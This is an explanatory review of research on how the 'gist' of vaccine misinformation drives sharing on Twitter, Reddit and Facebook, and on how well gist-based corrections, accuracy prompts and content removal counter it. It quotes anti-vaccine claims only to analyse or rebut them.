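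Topics that the researchers classed as misinformation, such as conspiracy theories, rumors and fake cures, made up 35.4% of the opponents' content and 11.3% of the supporters'. The supporters' figure may be too high, because many of them used Twitter to debunk anti-vaccine claims, and here too a topic could mix the claims with tweets debunking them. The researchers acknowledge this but expect it had little effect, because the debunking tweets would be less typical of the topic.

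The largest topic in both groups was the comparison of COVID-19 with other diseases, usually flu. Early in the pandemic, one Twitter user contrasted 10,000 flu deaths that year with no coronavirus deaths in America, and asked for "perspective not panic". Many supporters used the comparison to urge people to get a flu shot. Among accounts that tweeted mainly about vaccines, this topic made up 16.9% of the supporters' content and 13.4% of the opponents'. Jamison and colleagues classed it as less reliable discussion, not as misinformation. But it could mislead in the broader sense, because a reader could conclude that the new virus was nothing to worry about.

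These tweets fit the idea that people share a simple message when it connects with something they value, here vaccination. They fit a group explanation equally well, since supporters may have repeated what other supporters were posting. The study found that Twitter users retweeted opponents more than supporters, but it compared accounts and did not measure gist, so the opponents may have had more followers or more loyal ones.

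Implied meaning also seems to matter for persuasion. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* summarizes research on COVID-19 vaccine stories, including content fact-checkers had not flagged. The best predictor of a story's negative influence was how strongly it implied that vaccines are a health risk. A story can imply this without stating anything false, as in the mask example. But the result concerns what changed people's minds, which may differ from what they chose to share.

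### Causal gists on Reddit

Unlike these studies, the 2024 Reddit paper, which Reyna co-wrote, tried to measure gist in posts about COVID-19. The researchers collected 79,680 posts from 20 communities that Reddit had banned for denouncing public health measures. They instructed GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to decide whether each post claimed that one thing caused another, then extract the cause and the effect, and finally write a one-sentence gist.

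For instance, one user wrote that they had "felt like death" since getting a Pfizer vaccine, and the model produced a gist in which the vaccine was the cause. This method comes much closer to a causal gist than a list of words does. Six people rated samples of the output, and the gists averaged 4.5 out of 5 for how concisely they summarized the causal claim.

The method still made mistakes, including in the paper's examples. In one post, the writer asked why anyone was pushing vaccines on children when 99.995% of them survive infection. The model listed the push for vaccination as the cause and the children's survival as the effect, which is not what the writer meant. In another post, the writer complained that a gym had canceled their membership because they refused to wear a mask. That is a causal gist, but it may well be true, so the number of gists in these communities does not measure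 misinformation.

The model found 6,861 gists, so at most about 9% of the posts contained one. Even in communities devoted to opposing health measures, most posts did not make a causal claim that the method could detect, so causal gists cannot account for most of what people posted there. Gist may still be important, since a post can have a gist that isn't causal, such as "masks are pointless".

The researchers used Granger-causality tests to relate the gists to other trends. These tests check whether past values of one series, such as the number of gists, improve predictions of another, such as hospitalizations, beyond what the second series' own past provides. The volume of gists predicted upvotes and comments in the communities and was significantly related to national trends in vaccination and hospitalization.

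A Granger causality test does not establish that one thing causes another. The researchers found that the number of gists peaked around major news events, such as lockdowns and changes in mask rules. The same events could have led people to comment more on Reddit and to change their behavior offline. Twenty Reddit communities are also unlikely to have had much influence on national hospitalization rates, and more plausibly reflected arguments that many Americans were having elsewhere.

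The engagement test is also limited as evidence on sharing because it tracked the volume of gists over time, whereas Broniatowski's claim is about individual posts. Gists and upvotes could both rise in a busy week. A more direct test would compare posts with and without a causal gist in the same community on the same day.

### From harm to freedom

In *Facebook Pages, the “Disneyland” Measles Outbreak, and Promotion of Vaccine Refusal*, Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues studied posts from October 2009 to October 2019 on 204 Facebook pages that opposed vaccination. Over that decade, the pages came to rely less on claims that vaccines cause harm and more on the claim that refusing them is a civil right.

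This fits the part of fuzzy-trace theory that deals with values, since the new message appeals to freedom. Unlike the claim about autism, however, the message does not explain a harm. The study described what the pages posted but did not test whether the new message spread because of its gist. Another possible explanation is that activists adopted the language of rights because it helped them fight the laws proposed after the measles outbreak.

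The shift also limits what fact-checking can do. Fact-checkers can show that vaccines do not cause autism, but "I should be free to refuse a vaccine" is a moral claim that a person can hold while knowing that vaccines are safe.

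## Corrections that explain why a claim is false

Broniatowski's studies of sharing led him to propose ways of answering misinformation. The first was a script for doctors that he wrote with Hilyard and Dredze after the measles study. He later tested short explanations of why an article is false.

### A script for doctors

The American Academy of Pediatrics did not specify how doctors should present statistics about the risks and benefits of vaccines. *Effective vaccine communication during the disneyland measles outbreak* gives an example in which a doctor begins with the evidence about measles and its vaccine. Vaccines can have side effects, like any medicine, but most children who get the measles, mumps and rubella shot have none. Measles often puts children in hospital and can cause pneumonia, deafness, lifelong brain damage or death. The doctor then describes telling patients that taking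 any risk of serious complications from measles "just isn't worth it" and that vaccination is the best protection.

The researchers suggest that admitting to side effects may make the doctor more credible. Parents who have already read about side effects would have reason to distrust a doctor who left them out.

The last part of the script also counters the idea that doing nothing keeps a healthy child okay, by presenting the unvaccinated child as the one at risk. But a frightened parent could apply the same reasoning to the vaccine and decide that no risk of side effects is worth taking. The statistics address that concern, but they are probably what the parent will forget first.

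The script gives parents a gist, but it doesn't explain why a false claim is false. A parent who believes that vaccines cause autism could listen to all of it and still believe it.

### The two experiments

Broniatowski and colleagues tested corrections in the last two studies of their 2024 paper. In Study 3, they compared three responses to an article containing misinformation. A gist-based correction explained why the article was false, and a simple debunk stated only that it was false. In the verbatim condition, participants got relevant details and drew their own conclusions.

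In George Washington University's *Explaining the Gist of Why Misinformation Is False* (2024), the gist-based correction lowered people's intentions to share the misinformation. Study 4 replicated this result and found that the correction also lowered endorsement of the misinformation. The other two formats were less likely to prevent sharing. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

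The comparison is useful because different theories of why people share falsehoods predict different results. If people share them because they don't stop to think about accuracy, a correction that only says "this is false" should be enough. If they lack information, a correction with detailed facts should work best. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that explaining why the claim is false will work best, because the explanation tells readers what the facts mean.

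But the gist-based correction both interpreted the facts and told readers that the article was false, while the verbatim condition did neither. The details may have done worse only because readers had to work out for themselves that the article was false. Adding a condition that gave the same details followed by a conclusion would help show whether this was the reason. It would also be a closer test of the doctors' script, which gives details and then a conclusion.

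The advantage of an explanation over a bare denial is less surprising. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, a paper on why people hold on to beliefs after a correction, distinguishes retractions, which only state that something is incorrect, from refutations, which offer an alternative explanation. Its review of earlier research reports that refutations are more effective. It also recommends that the alternative be about as complex as the original claim and explain as much. The finding that refutations work better supports Broniatowski's advice, but any theory in which people respond to reasons would predict it too.

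Researchers disagree about how long a correction should be. The same review concludes that long refutations appear to work better than one-sentence ones. *Misinformation, misconceptions and conspiracy theories in communication*, from the psychologist Dolores Albarracín's Social Action Lab, reports that detailed corrections have less impact than succinct ones, apparently because the detail reminds people of the misinformation. Fuzzy-trace theory suggests that both findings could be right, because extra words help when they complete an explanation and hurt when they add facts for the reader to interpret. Testing this would require varying a correction's length separately from its gist.

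The theory also predicts that people should remember an explanation longer than a list of details, because gist lasts longer in memory. *Predicting User Engagement in Health Misinformation Correction on Social Media Platforms* (2025), a Taiwanese study that uses the theory, cites earlier work in which a brief explanation had more lasting benefits than a "false" label.

The 2023 preprint by Broniatowski and colleagues described three experiments. The first two examined why people intended to share articles, including whether they judged them true or plausible, and only the third developed a correction. The published paper has two experiments, and both test corrections.

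In both versions, the researchers measured what people said they would share. These answers are informative because earlier research has found that people on Twitter share more of the headlines that survey participants say they would share. But that research compared headlines, so it doesn't establish that a correction that lowers intentions to share will lower actual sharing by the same amount, especially on a platform where many people scroll past the correction.

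Changing people's beliefs may reduce sharing. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), Chinese readers were less willing to share a debunked claim when they had correctly judged it false. However, they made that judgment before deciding whether to share the claim, which may have made them think more about accuracy than usual. People also share some claims that they know are false, and explaining why those claims are false would tell them nothing new. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people shared such claims because they expected social rewards or found the claims interesting or entertaining.

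### Fact checks

Many fact checks resemble the bare denial in these experiments. In 2021, for example, a Google search for "vaccine mRNA" returned an answer stating that an mRNA vaccine cannot change a person's DNA. A reader could accept that and still think vaccines are dangerous.

Reyna and colleagues cite research by Nyhan and others in which fact checks changed people's judgments of whether a claim was true but not their broader attitudes. Fuzzy-trace theory can explain this, because someone who distrusts vaccines may have a general sense that they are dangerous, a gist that doesn't depend on any one claim. But misinformation itself has a similar pattern of effects. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that it typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller ones on attitudes, and small ones on intentions. So the gist-based correction in Study 4 lowered endorsement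 but may have done little to make anyone more willing to get vaccinated.

Van der Linden and colleagues find that it is fairly rare for corrections to make people hold their false beliefs more firmly, though such backfire effects are a common worry.

Delay is a more serious problem. In *Q&A with Vanderbilt professor Lisa Fazio on misinformation about science* (Vanderbilt University, 2025), the psychologist explains that fact checks tend to appear after most people have seen the misinformation. Repetition makes a claim seem truer, and the first few exposures have the largest effect. Gist-based corrections would be no faster, since someone still has to investigate the claim and find a simple way to explain what is wrong with it.

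In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checking program with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. Fazio considers such notes a useful supplement but thinks professional fact-checkers are necessary. Broniatowski proposed a "third path" in George Washington University's *GW Study on Misinformation Earns APA Editor’s Choice Recognition* (2025). Under this proposal, platforms would work with fact-checkers, and perhaps with the users who write notes, to offer guidance on how to explain why a post is misinformation and how it might harm readers or people they care about.

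### True statements that mislead

A 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline is a hard case for fact-checkers. It reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were investigating why. All of this was true, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had killed him. The article was the most shared story on Facebook in the first quarter of that year.

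Edelson, Reyna and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Misinformation Across the Lifespan*, distinguish between verbatim truth and gist truth. The headline about a death after vaccination was true in its details but suggested a false gist. People also sometimes share a claim they know is literally false, because they believe its gist. Correcting the details will not help much in either case. A gist-based correction of the headline could explain that when millions of people get a vaccine, some will die soon afterwards of unrelated causes.

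But it is not always clear that such a story needs correcting. According to the Pulitzer Center, the article itself made clear that the authorities had not established a link, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan does not think it is useful to call the story misinformation. Fact-checkers who judge the gist of an article have more discretion than those who check its statements, and they could "correct" accurate journalism because of what some readers might take from it.

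### Accuracy prompts

Accuracy prompts avoid this problem because nobody has to decide which posts are misleading. They are based on the inattention theory, according to which people can often tell true claims from false ones but don't think about accuracy when deciding what to share.

There is good evidence that deciding what to share can distract people from judging what is true. In *Social media* (2023), Reyna discusses an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which people were worse at telling true from false information when they first had to decide whether to share it. She concludes that people know more about what is true than they sometimes appear to.

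Accuracy prompts have had modest effects. Calianos, Seo and colleagues, in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, studied 785 American Facebook or Twitter users who shared political content. Some of them judged the accuracy of one headline before rating how likely they were to share 12 others. The prompt widened the gap between sharing ratings for true and false headlines by 0.14 points on a six-point scale. Ratings for true and false headlines each changed by about 0.07 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The wider gap was also no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In a broader sample that included people who didn't share political news, the prompt had no detectable effect.

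Field trials provide better evidence because they measure actual sharing, which the experiments on gist-based corrections did not. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports experiments with about 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users, in which ads reminding people to think about accuracy reduced the sharing of misinformation. On Facebook the reduction was small, at 2.6% in the hour after a user received the ad. The ads work without anyone having to identify and refute each false claim.

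Reyna and her co-authors argue that prompts will fail against posts that state accurate facts but give a false impression, such as those about the Danish mask trial. They also note that prompts can make people less likely to share true but implausible stories. These are good reasons not to rely only on prompts. But the two remedies have different purposes, since a prompt gets people to use knowledge they already have, and an explanation can provide knowledge they lack. Reyna herself compares misinformation to cancer, which has no single cure.

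In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) want platforms to change what they reward by telling users whether others trust their posts. If sharing is mostly a habit trained by likes, this could have a more lasting effect than a reminder. However, Clearer Thinking found problems in Ceylan and Wood's earlier study of habitual sharers, which is a reason to want independent tests.

### Removing posts

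In late 2020, Facebook began removing anti-vaccine content, in addition to flagging posts and ranking them lower. To study what happened next, Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022) collected about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups for *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*. They used trends from before the policy to project what would have happened without it.

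| | Posts, compared with the projection | Engagement, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | 37% lower |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 63% lower | 52% higher |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 26% lower | 13% lower |

These figures are averages, and engagement with the anti-vaccine pages repeatedly returned to the projected level. The researchers attribute the recovery partly to how Facebook works. Page administrators linked to one another's pages, so followers who lost one page could find others. The share of posts with such links fell after the policy but had recovered by June 2021.

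Among the content that remained on anti-vaccine pages, a topic about severe side effects and deaths from COVID-19 vaccines rose to 314% above its projection. But the vaccine rollout began at around the same time, and earlier trends could not predict how much people would talk about side effects. The topic rose only 16% more than the corresponding topic on pro-vaccine pages, so the news probably explains most of the increase. The news may also explain some of the engagement in anti-vaccine groups, since engagement in pro-vaccine groups exceeded its projection from August to October 2021.

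The study still gives a reason to doubt that removal is enough, because in its simulation removal worked best when people's demand for misinformation also fell. Good explanations might reduce that demand, but the researchers did not test them.

### Is giving people a gist persuasion?

One objection to gist-based corrections is that supplying the bottom line tells people what to think. Reyna and her co-authors reply that a gist interpretation differs from both neutral facts and "simply persuasion", which attempts to change values and beliefs. Fuzzy-trace theory separates interpreting facts from applying values, so a doctor can explain what the evidence means and parents can then decide according to their own values.

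This answer works best for corrections about causes. If a fact-checker explains why vaccination and the first signs of autism often occur close together, others can check the explanation, and the fact-checker isn't telling parents what to value. But a correction is still an attempt to change a belief, so it has something in common with persuasion as the authors describe it.

The answer is weaker for the doctors' script, because a doctor who says a risk "isn't worth it" is weighing the outcomes for the parent. Broniatowski's proposal to align fact checks with users' values also goes beyond interpreting facts. This may be fine, since many patients want a recommendation from their doctor. But it would be more accurate to defend the script as open persuasion that comes with the evidence than to deny that it is persuasion.

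A message that supports vaccination can also have a harmful gist. Reyna and her co-authors describe a Russian troll's tweet that called vaccination a parent's choice, the "choice of a color of a little coffin". They say it contains no misinformation as such, but its gist is that people who defend vaccine choice are killers. Parents with honest questions would probably feel insulted.

### When the value is freedom

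Another objection is that the right gist may not change a person's decision. Reyna and her co-authors give the example of someone who agrees that vaccines are safe but opposes a universal COVID-19 vaccine mandate because they value freedom. More evidence of safety will not change this person's mind about the mandate, because they already believe vaccines are safe.

Broniatowski and his coauthors argue that communicators have to pay attention to both how people interpret information and the values they apply to it. They expect people to make decisions more consistent with their values when a gist shows how those values apply. On this view, a correction can succeed even if the person still opposes a health mandate.

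That is a reasonable standard for informed choice, but it may disappoint a health agency that wants more people vaccinated. There is some room for agreement, because freedom is an argument against mandates, not against choosing to get vaccinated. A person who opposes the mandate may also care about protecting an elderly parent. In a study of flu vaccination that the authors cite, people who endorsed simple values such as not wanting to hurt others were more likely to get vaccinated. This association doesn't establish that reminding people of such values would change what they do.

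### One claim, three corrections

The following example corrections do not come from the experiments. They all respond to the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

| Format | Correction |
|---|---|
| Bare denial | This is false. The vaccine does not cause autism. |
| Facts without a conclusion | In the United States, children usually get the first dose at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years. Many parents of autistic children first notice signs in the child's second year. Studies have compared autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found similar rates. |
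| Gist-based correction | This is false. The signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get this vaccine, so the vaccine can look like the cause. But children who don't get it are just as likely to be autistic. |

The gist-based correction explains why the claim seemed believable and would be easy for a parent to repeat to someone else. It does not explain why a particular child is autistic.
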